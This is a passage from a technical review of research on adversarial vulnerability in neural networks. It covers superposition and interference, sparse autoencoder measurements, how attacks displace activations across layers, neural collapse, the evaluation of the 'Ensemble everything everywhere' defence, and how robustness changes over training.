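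In two dimensions, much of the correlation follows from the attack's success alone. To change the answer from s to t, an attack must shift h in a direction less than 90 degrees from w_t − w_s. If the ten classes are spread evenly around a circle, random shifts within that half of the plane give an average correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The measured correlation of 0.89 is higher, so the attacks do follow the predicted direction closely, but it exceeds this random baseline by much less than it exceeds zero.

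Accuracy was another possible confound. The vision transformers classified 58.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly at m = 2, compared with 89.3% at m = 10, so the profiles might have matched better in the narrow networks because those networks were worse classifiers. This is unlikely, because ResNet-50's accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% at all four widths and the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

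### Robust accuracy barely changed

A more direct test of the superposition account is to measure whether narrower networks are easier to fool. Stevinson and colleagues did this for the CIFAR-10 vision transformers in a separate evaluation that also included images with common corruptions such as blur and noise.

| Dimensions | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | PGD, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
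| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on corrupted images fell along with ordinary accuracy as the layer narrowed, while robust accuracy was low at every width. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is not a general effect of reduced capacity.

The same figures are a problem for the superposition account. Narrowing the layer from ten dimensions to two raised the average overlap between classes fivefold, but lowered robust accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share that survived it was higher in the narrow network (about 20%, compared with 15% in the ten-dimensional one). Some of this difference is a selection effect, because the narrow network classifies only the easier images correctly. In the two-dimensional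 toy networks, by contrast, tighter packing had removed most of the robust accuracy.

The attack budget may have been too large to reveal a difference, because it already made the network misclassify most images at every width. Interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, could also have caused most of the vulnerability. Measuring the robust accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks at several smaller budgets would be a better test, because their ordinary accuracy hardly changes with width. For those networks, Stevinson and colleagues report only the correlation and the overlap.

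### Weight decay in place of a bottleneck

A layer with far more dimensions than classes may still use only a few of them. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and trained vision transformers with increasing weight decay. They defined the effective dimension as the number of principal directions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. The layer had 384 dimensions, but its effective dimension was much lower.

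| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation of profiles | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Superposition in the last layer may therefore arise without a built-in bottleneck. However, the number of dimensions cannot fully explain the rising correlation. Weight decay gave a correlation of 0.79 with eight effective dimensions, but an explicit layer of only five dimensions gave 0.59. Nine dimensions are also enough to give ten classes equal and therefore harmless overlaps, yet the correlation at nine was already 0.68. Heavy weight decay must have changed something else, such as how evenly the network used its remaining dimensions.

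Stevinson and colleagues warn that standard weight decay may create adversarial vulnerability by accident. The experiment gives little support for this because it measured the correlation rather than robust accuracy.

### Estimating superposition with sparse autoencoders

Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real network, so they varied robustness and estimated how superposition changed. They used published ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5.

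Their estimate relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to break another network's activations down into features. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the vector:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x′ = sum over i of zᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction that researchers hope matches a feature the network uses. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′ while limiting how many entries of z are active. Researchers can limit the number by penalising the sum of the entries or by keeping only the k largest. Gorton and Lewis used the second method for their main comparison, with k set to 8, 16 and 32.

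The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately at a given k. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because more superposition gives an autoencoder more features to learn, with more of them active on each image, and makes the overlapping directions harder to separate. They could not think of any other change that would lower the reconstruction error.

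One such change is a drop in the number of directions along which the activations vary. If one layer's activations vary along eight directions at right angles and another's vary along 40, an autoencoder limited to eight active features can rebuild the first perfectly but not the second, although neither layer has any superposition. Adversarial training could reduce the number of directions if it makes a network discard fragile features, as Elimadi found in toy networks. The reconstruction error would then fall whether or not interference had caused the vulnerability.

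Attacked images also activated more features in the autoencoders. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD. Interference might cause this, but an autoencoder could also use more features for any image unlike those it was trained on.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues obtained a different result with a different measure. They also begin with a sparse autoencoder, but look at how activity is spread across its features instead of at its error. For each feature, they add up its activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives the feature's share pᵢ. The number of effective features F is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

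F = exp(−sum over i of pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the estimate of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer carries more effective features than it has neurons. In toy networks, where the correct values can be calculated from the weights, the estimates from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with those values.

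If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should lower F. Bereska and colleagues tested this with several network designs on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, and found changes in both directions:

- **Difficulty of the task.** With two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, F fell by up to 60%.
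- **Size of the network.** Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost effective features on every task. Those with 512 units gained them, even with ten classes.
- **Depth of the layer.** In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. At a quarter of the usual width, the rise in the deep layers disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding protective features, while a network short of capacity must drop some features. Some results do not fit this account. For example, with three classes, mild adversarial training raised F and stronger training lowered it again.

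The proposal could reconcile these results with the ResNet18 experiment. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a network with the same design has much less capacity to spare and should lose features. The two measures could also disagree about the same network, because F depends on how evenly activity is shared, while the reconstruction error depends on how much the autoencoder misses.

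A rise in F along with robustness rules out the simplest version of the superposition account, in which the number of features determines vulnerability. Interference could still be a cause, because F does not measure the angles between features. A layer with spare dimensions can add features without adding overlaps, and some crowded arrangements are harmless. To test the account properly, researchers would need to measure or change the overlaps themselves. Bereska and colleagues suggest constraining superposition in a real network and then measuring its robustness. Narrowing the last layer comes close to that experiment, and it hardly changed robust accuracy.

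### A matched pair of language models

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) extends the comparison to language. The attack changes embeddings, the vectors that represent a language model's input tokens, because text can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can. Elimadi trained a standard version and several adversarial versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights), all starting from the same copy and using the same billion tokens in the same order. The attack could change each token's vector by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length.

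The attack raised the loss by 0.362 in the most robust version and by 1.642 in the standard one. Both versions were more than 99% accurate at indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something in a sentence with two names.

Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less squared error, or about 12% less after adjusting for the scale of the activations. The robust model also used 26% fewer autoencoder features on the name task (1,196 compared with 1,612).

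To check that this was not an artifact of using autoencoders, Elimadi measured how quickly the variance of the activations falls from one principal direction to the next. It fell faster in the more robust models, so their activations were concentrated in fewer directions. This confirms that robust models have simpler representations, but it also supports the rival explanation of the ResNet18 result, since an autoencoder would reconstruct such activations better even if interference did not change. The robust model also scored lower on a task that involves comparing years (0.442 versus 0.671), so it may have lost some useful features.

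Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces each model's behaviour on the name task. To reproduce 95% of that behaviour, the robust model needed about 2,000 connections and the standard model about 16,000. At 85% both needed about 1,000, and at 70% the standard model needed fewer than the robust one, so simpler representations do not always mean a simpler mechanism.

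The comparison has two main limits. An attacker who can only type text cannot make arbitrary changes to embeddings. Also, as in the ResNet18 study, only adversarial training varied, so the results cannot show whether superposition made the standard model vulnerable.

### Neurons that carry one concept

The superposition account assumes that networks pack their features tightly enough for interference to matter. Some of the best-known evidence for this came from neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence.

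Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the essay as a working hypothesis. The essay re-examines InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied such neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. With later design improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that flaws in the original design, made worse by weak tools, caused the confusion that researchers had attributed to superposition.

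Studies of language models suggest the same. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Its co-authors include Cammarata and Lewis; Lewis and Gorton had earlier argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. Neurons often fired on unrelated inputs, but they added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

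These findings weaken one argument for heavy interference, but neurons with a single meaning can still interfere with each other. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 such neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron has a single meaning.

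Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a grammar task almost perfectly. Explanations built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from individual coordinates of the layers' outputs. Concepts therefore line up with neurons inside a layer, but not with single coordinates of the residual stream that the layer writes to.

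The effect of the overlaps depends on how many neurons are active together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore have more active neurons that could interfere with each other, although some also have wider residual streams to hold them.

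Overlaps between feature directions can be harmless in ordinary use and still help an attacker. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. If 1,000 neurons with random output directions each change by 0.1 in unrelated ways, the readout of another feature typically shifts by about 0.05. If an attacker could choose the sign of every change, the shift would be about 1.6, more than enough to imitate a feature of strength 1. Real output vectors are not random, and no attacker controls neurons independently, but the calculation shows why a low rate of mixed concepts in sampled cases does not rule out superposition as a source of adversarial vulnerability. An attacker searches for the rare inputs on which small overlaps add up.

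## Measurements of internal activations under attack

If small changes add up inside a network, the effect of an attack should grow from layer to layer. Researchers can check this by comparing the network's activations for an image before and after an attack. In ordinary image classifiers, the activations in the early layers change little, while those in the last layers resemble the activations for an image of another class.

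### Relative displacement

To compare layers, researchers divide the change in a layer's activations by the size of those activations. If f_l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l for an image x, and x′ is the altered image, the relative displacement is

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Without the division, a layer that simply doubled all its inputs would appear to double the damage.

Even modest amplification at each layer compounds quickly across layers. If each layer multiplies the relative displacement by 1.5, ten layers multiply it by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a 1% change to the image becomes a 58% change in the activations. If each layer multiplies it by 1.2, the same change grows to only about 6%.

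A displacement of 58% is hard to interpret without two comparisons. One is with random noise of the same size as the attack perturbation. If the noise grows just as much, the network is sensitive to changes of every kind, but if only the attack perturbation grows, it must lie along directions that the network amplifies.

The displacement caused by an attack can also be compared with the distance between classes. Suppose a layer's activations are (100, 1) for a typical cat and (100, −1) for a typical dog. Changing one into the other moves the activation vector by only 2% of its length, because the first number is large for every image and doesn't distinguish the classes. Some large networks have a few massive activations that could distort relative displacement in this way. Dividing the displacement by the typical distance between unaltered images instead avoids the problem.

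### Errors that grow with depth

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured relative displacement to find out why a defence had failed. They trained two networks to remove adversarial noise from ImageNet photographs before the photographs reached the Inception v3 classifier. One was a denoising autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow layer and rebuilds it, and the other was a U-net, which has extra connections that preserve fine detail. The table gives results for attacks with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

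| Source of the attack | Denoiser | Remaining pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 and similar networks | None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Inception v3 and similar networks | Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| Inception v3 and similar networks | U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| A different network, Inception v4 | None | 0.0451 | 41.0% |
| A different network, Inception v4 | Autoencoder | 0.0369 | 48.8% |
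| A different network, Inception v4 | U-net | 0.0181 | 55.7% |

The U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error from attacks on Inception v3, but accuracy did not improve. Liao and colleagues found that the classifier progressively amplified the small remaining error until it changed the prediction, which they called the error amplification effect.

Accuracy depends on the direction of the remaining error as well as its size. The U-net left about the same pixel error on both kinds of attack, but accuracy was 13.8% on the first and 55.7% on the second. On the first kind, the autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-net but gave much better accuracy.

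Liao and colleagues then trained the U-net to restore the classifier's activations near the output rather than the pixels. This version won a competition for adversarial defences. But they generated the attacks without taking the denoiser into account, so the results are better evidence of amplification than of the defence's strength.

### Making one image's activations match another's

Two years earlier, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had attacked the activations directly. Their method starts with a source image x and a target image x_t from another class. It then looks for an altered image x′ that solves

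minimise ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x_t)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

The altered image still looks like the source, but its activations at layer l resemble those of the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that Sabour and colleagues checked this by converting the altered image's activations back into a picture, which resembled the target.

An attacker can target an internal layer and move its activations close to those of an unrelated image. Ordinary attacks target only the network's final output, so they don't necessarily have this effect on earlier layers.

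### Layers that still give the right answer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (*Ensemble everything everywhere*, 2024) tested how ordinary attacks affect the earlier layers. They took a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10, froze its weights, and trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of each layer. They then attacked the network's final classification with perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞ norm.

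The probes on most layers were almost as accurate on attacked images as on unaltered ones. When an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, for example, the probes on most layers still classified it as a dog. Accuracy collapsed only in the last few layers, which were also the only ones where the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan next attacked the probes at five depths, one at a time. Each attack reduced the targeted probe's accuracy to zero but did much less damage to the others. Attacks on early layers left the middle and late probes mostly correct, and attacks on middle layers spared both the early and late ones.

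This implies that later layers amplify changes in some directions and suppress changes in others. If every change grew with depth, as in the simplest account of amplification, an attack strong enough to fool an early layer would also fool all the later ones. An attack on the output therefore has to use directions that the later layers do not suppress.

### The defence built on those layers

If an attack fools only some layers, a vote among all of them might resist it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the probes with a rule called CrossMax. After two adjustments to the scores, it takes each class's third-highest score across the layers, so an extreme score from one layer cannot determine the result. They also gave the network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. Without adversarial training, their best combination of networks reached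 about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Most of that robustness came from gradient masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and found that random noise and CrossMax made the loss too jagged for gradient attacks to follow. They also modified the network so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack code found one for only 60% of the images.

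Their own attack, by contrast, computed its changes on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then applied those changes to the real defence. They also averaged each gradient over many draws of the random noise. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images as they added each step.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
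| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Changes computed on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Different loss and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Attacking each image with both this method and a self-adjusting version of PGD lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. These results are corrected, because Fort found a bug in the first version of the evaluation that had allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size.

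The probe measurements are still valid for attacks on the final answer, but they do not show that the early layers are robust, because those attacks were not designed to fool the early layers. An attacker who targets all the layers can usually fool enough of them at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own results had suggested this. Without the multiple resolutions, averaging the probes' scores gave no more protection than the last layer alone, and both failed at a perturbation budget of about 3/255.

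### Tight clusters that break up

The last layers can be very orderly on unaltered images. When training continues after a classifier fits all its training examples, the activations just before the class scores often settle into a simple pattern called neural collapse, which has four parts:

- All images of a class have nearly the same activations, so each class shrinks towards its mean.
- Measured from the centre of all the data, the class means are equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which gives about 96 degrees for ten classes.
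- Each class's weights in the last layer point in the same direction as its mean.
- The network's answer is the class with the nearest mean.

Earlier work claimed that neural collapse helps networks resist attacks. Interference between class directions should also be harmless under neural collapse, because every pair of directions overlaps equally.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes through the data. They then altered the training images with either PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255 or random noise of about the same overall size. The noise hardly disturbed the clustering of images by class, but under PGD, images of the same class no longer clustered together and accuracy fell to zero.

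Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the class the network wrongly assigned them, and found that the mean of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's ordinary mean. They call this "cluster leaping". They then pushed every image towards the next class in the list. All of these attacks succeeded, and the images formed new, looser clusters around the means of their target classes.

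The geometry of neural collapse gives a rough idea of how far the activations move. With ten classes, two class means are about 1.5 times as far from each other as each is from the centre, so a complete leap is a relative displacement of about 150%. In the input, a change of 8/255 to every pixel of a mid-grey image is a relative displacement of about 6%. The attack's effect therefore grows about 24-fold, which would take a gain of only about 1.2 per layer in an 18-layer network. (The two percentages use different reference points, so the estimate is approximate.)

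The early layers again changed much less. For each layer, Su and colleagues built a classifier that assigned an image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers, these classifiers were still about 40% accurate on attacked images, even though the full network got every one wrong. This agrees with the probe results of Fort and Lakshminarayanan, but both attacks targeted only the output.

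### Why clean clusters do not guarantee robustness

The attack did not break up the clusters in adversarially trained networks. Attacked and unaltered training images formed the same arrangement, although the attacked ones were more spread out. But neural collapse is not necessary for robustness. Su and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, which penalises a network for giving different predictions on unaltered and attacked versions of an image. These networks were robust even though their clusters were about ten times looser than those from adversarial training.

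Training a network to form tight clusters is also not enough to make it robust. In *CÆNL*, Alqithami (2026) penalized activations that were too spread out within each class compared with the distance between classes. In several experiments this improved accuracy on unaltered images, but accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was near zero. Alqithami also gives a mathematical counterexample to the idea that the arrangement of unaltered images can guarantee robustness.

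For example, suppose two input numbers each identify an image's class. The first is +1 or −1, and the second is +0.01 or −0.01. One network outputs the sign of the first number, and another outputs the sign of the second. On every unaltered image, the two networks have identical activations, which form perfectly tight clusters at +1 and −1. But an attacker has to change an input by 1 to fool the first network and by only 0.01 to fool the second.

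These networks differ in how steeply their activations respond to changes in the input, which depends on the patterns they learned to use. Measurements on unaltered images cannot distinguish the networks. Su and colleagues' results suggest that overlap between class directions in the last layer is not the main cause of the vulnerability they measured, because the networks were easy to fool even when that layer was close to its ideal arrangement. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible.

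### Comparison with neurons in the monkey brain

Biological vision seems to cope with small changes that fool ordinary networks, so one might expect its neurons to respond more steadily than network units. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They used implanted electrodes to record from 21 sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and compared the responses with those of units just before the final layer of several image classifiers.

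For each site or unit, researchers looked for the small image change that shifted its response the most. They divided the size of that shift by the standard deviation of the response across many unaltered images, so a value of 1 means the attack shifted the response by as much as it typically varies between images.

Because no one can compute gradients through a monkey's brain, Guo and colleagues fitted an artificial network to recordings of its neurons, attacked that network, and showed the resulting images to the monkey. They added the new recordings to the training data and repeated the process over six days. For image changes with an L2 norm of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. These attacks changed the neurons' responses much more than random noise did.

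In a standard ResNet50, attacks changed the average unit's activation by more than ten times its normal variation. The responses of biological neurons changed about a tenth as much, and units in two adversarially trained networks changed slightly less than the neurons did. Because the attacks on the brain relied on an imperfect model, the measured value is a lower bound on the neurons' true sensitivity.

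The neurons' preferences were also easy to change. At 17 sites, a change with an average L2 length of 4.0 was enough for an image from a site's least preferred category to produce as strong a response as one from its favourite category. At a length of 10, the altured images produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite categories. For scale, changing a single pixel from black to white has an L2 length of 1.73. People shown pairs of images detected changes of length 1 only 51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

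If the stability of single units determined robustness, monkeys should be about as easy to fool as an adversarially trained network. Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate vision is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors of single neurons by combining the responses of many neurons or through processing in a later area. Their experiment also attacked each site separately, whereas fooling a classifier requires moving many units together in a direction that changes its answer.

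### When harmless changes move activations almost as far

The difference between the size and the direction of a change also appears in models that answer questions about images. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) altered the inputs of these models in non-adversarial ways that should not affect the answer, such as shifting the image by a few pixels or rewording the question. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL changed its answer for 36% of images in response to at least one of 27 visual changes.

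One study altered each of hundreds of inputs in two ways, one that changed the answer and one that did not, and measured how far each alteration moved the activations at every layer. On average, the answer-changing alteration moved the activations at least as far as the harmless one in every layer. But for visual changes, the gap narrowed in the last layers, where it had been expected to be large. For rewordings, the gap shrank and then widened again towards the end.

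A narrow gap is less surprising in a layer with thousands of dimensions. Suppose a harmless change moves the activations 10 units in directions that don't affect the choice between "yes" and "no". Another change moves them 10 units in such directions and 2 units along the direction that separates the two answers. The second change is only 2% longer, at √(10² + 2²) or about 10.2 units, but the 2 units along the separating direction may be enough to change the answer.

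The two versions may also have differed in strength, since the visual changes ranged from four-pixel shifts to 30-degree rotations. Total displacement is therefore a poor predictor of whether an answer will change. A better measure would count only movement towards the competing answer.

### Stability and robust accuracy

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, November 2026) appears to find that defences for small digit classifiers can rank in opposite orders on stability and accuracy. The researchers trained 48 networks on 1,000 MNIST images each. Three had standard training, and the other 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets. For each network, the researchers compressed the activations before the final layer to three dimensions, then divided their average displacement by the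 typical distance between those of unaltered images.

Ismalej and colleagues used three attacks. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget. What they call the L∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and then multiplies by the budget, so only the most sensitive pixels change by close to the full budget. The third attack scales the gradient to a fixed L2 length. When they tested each network against the attack it had trained on, the networks trained on the L∞ attack lost the least accuracy. But at the three largest budgets, these networks' activations moved the furthest on average across all three attacks.

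The reversal is mostly due to testing the networks on different attacks. At 32/255, the largest budget and the one used in the table, the L∞ attack had an average L2 length of 0.64, compared with 2.63 for FGSM, so the networks trained on the L∞ attack faced a much easier test.

| Training | Accuracy lost, attack used in training | Accuracy lost, FGSM | Displacement, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | n/a | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
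| Adversarial, L∞ attack | 17.3 points | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 32.6 points | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Under the same FGSM attack, the three kinds of network rank in the same order by accuracy and by displacement, but the size of each defence's benefit depends on the measure. Compared with standard training, training on the L∞ attack reduced displacement by 28% but accuracy loss by only 16%. Training on FGSM reduced displacement by 50% and accuracy loss by 62%.

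The results also depend on which attack is used to compare the networks. Under the L2 attack at the same budget level, the networks trained on that attack lost 39.8 points of accuracy, while those trained on FGSM lost 47.0. All the attacks took a single step, so gradient masking could also have affected the scores, and the networks might rank differently under PGD.

Under the same strong attack, a network with less stable activations can still be more accurate, because accuracy also depends on how far the activations were from the decision boundary before the attack. If the attack moves one network's activations 0.2 units towards another class and the boundary is 0.1 units away, the answer changes. If it moves another network's activations 0.3 units and the boundary is 0.4 units away, the answer stays the same.

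Adversarial training can therefore help by reducing the movement or by increasing the distance to the boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured that distance in the input space for 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it. Both properties depended much more on the training method than on the network's design or its accuracy on unaltered images.

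## Training runs in which vulnerability grows

The distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary can also shrink during a single training run, while accuracy on unaltered images improves. Standard training is not designed to keep that distance large, so some loss of robustness is unsurprising. The loss is more surprising in adversarial training, where the network trains on attacked images throughout and can still become more vulnerable to attacks on new images.

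### Training past the lowest test loss

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked vulnerability during training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, the largest size they used. The network had eight convolutional layers with 64 channels each, followed by a layer that computed the class scores. Their PGD attack could change each pixel by at most about a fifth of one brightness step.

The paper compares the 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with the lowest cross-entropy loss on test images to the last 20 epochs of training. The test loss stopped falling after about 40 to 50 epochs and then rose. Over the same later epochs, the error on unaltered test images kept falling, but PGD changed the network's answer on more images. The paper plots these changes without stating their size, but it describes the damage to robustness as severe and concludes that the last few points of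 accuracy require much larger gradients.

The network's growing confidence explains how the test loss can rise while the error falls. With two classes and a margin m between the correct logit and the wrong one, the size of the loss gradient is that of the margin's gradient multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m). If further training doubles every logit, the loss gradient shrinks to about a tenth of its former size for an image classified correctly with a margin of 3, but doubles for an image misclassified with a margin of −3. Late in training, a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly but still gets some test images wrong. The average gradient should therefore shrink on training images and grow on test images, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed both changes after about 50 epochs.

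Higher confidence alone cannot explain the rise in vulnerability. Doubling every logit raises the network's confidence but leaves its predictions unchanged, even on attacked images. If PGD changes more predictions as training continues, the decision boundaries have probably moved closer to the test images. Fitting wrong labels may be one reason. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, the network was robust after a single pass through the training data but fragile once it had fitted the wrong labels. Fitting the last few difficult photographs might also require the network's output to change steeply between similar images, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not test this.

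### A bound that grows with every epoch

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, offer a theoretical reason to expect vulnerability to grow. They mainly study graph networks, which classify items using the links between them, but they also prove a version for ordinary networks. If an attacker changes the input by at most ε in L2 norm, the output changes by at most

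ε × product over all layers of (2^t · ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) · ‖W\*‖)

Here t is the number of epochs, W₀ is a layer's starting weights and W\* is the weights that training converges towards.

The formula combines two facts. First, a layer can stretch a change in its input by at most the norm of its weight matrix, so the product of these norms limits the total effect. Second, a single step of gradient descent can at most double the distance between the current weights and W\*. The gradient is zero at W\* and, for a smooth loss, its norm is at most a constant L times the distance from W\*, so with a learning rate η of at most 1/L, no step can be longer than that distance.

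The factor 2^t reaches about 10³⁰ after 100 epochs. Ennadir and colleagues note that it can be replaced by (1 + ηL)^t, which grows roughly linearly when η is small. But this linear approximation fails once ηLt is no longer small. With ηL = 0.01, (1 + ηL)^t is about 21,000 after 1,000 epochs, while the approximation gives 11.

A growing upper bound shows only that the guarantee weakens, not that the network becomes more vulnerable. The bound allows the weights to move farther from W\* at every step, although the theorem assumes that they converge to it. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, the same method gives a bound that shrinks over time. The losses of deep networks are generally not strongly convex, so neither bound shows whether vulnerability grows or shrinks in practice. The bound also doubles if the last layer's weights double, even though this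 changes none of the network's classifications.

In the experiments, a two-layer graph network classified research papers in two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer. The attacks altered 10% to 40% of the links. As training continued, accuracy on the unaltered graphs rose to a plateau, while accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then fell. The fall agrees with the theory's prediction, but the bound grows from the first epoch, so it cannot explain the earlier rise.

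The experiments on starting weights provide better evidence about factors other than training time. Ennadir and colleagues kept the number of epochs and the learning rate the same and drew the starting weights from wider distributions. Networks that started with larger weights were more vulnerable, and attack success differed by 5% to 15% at the larger attack budgets. For an ordinary network on handwritten digits, accuracy under attack differed by about 60% between the best and worst of four initialization methods, although accuracy on unaltered digits was similar. Those methods differ in more than weight size, so the 60% difference does not measure the effect of size alone.

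### The "uncertainty principle" claim

In *Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Neural Network Vulnerabilities* (National Science Review), Zhang and Meng (2024) argue more broadly that a network becomes vulnerable as it becomes more precise, for the same mathematical reason that no one can determine both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly. An earlier paper from the same group, *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), called the trade-off between accuracy and robustness an intrinsic property of networks.

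Zhang and Meng treat the loss for a given class as a function of the input and rescale it to a function ψ whose square integrates to 1. They then treat ψ² as a probability density over inputs. For each input number i, Δxᵢ is the standard deviation of that number under the density, and Δpᵢ is the corresponding spread of the slope of ψ. Their result is

Δxᵢ · Δpᵢ ≥ ½

so a more concentrated ψ must have steeper slopes.

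The inequality holds for any smooth function that fades to zero far from its centre. Its proof uses only integration by parts and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, not any property of networks, data or training, so it applies equally to robust and fragile classifiers. On a bounded space such as the set of images, it also requires ψ to be zero at the edges. Without that condition, a constant function on pixel values from 0 to 1 has a spread of 0.29 and a slope of zero, so their product is 0 and the inequality fails. There is no particular reason for a network's loss to be zero at the edges of image space.

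Even where the inequality holds, it only sets a minimum, so a network well above it could become both more precise and less sensitive. Δxᵢ describes where the loss is concentrated across all possible inputs, not how often the network classifies real images correctly, so it does not measure accuracy.

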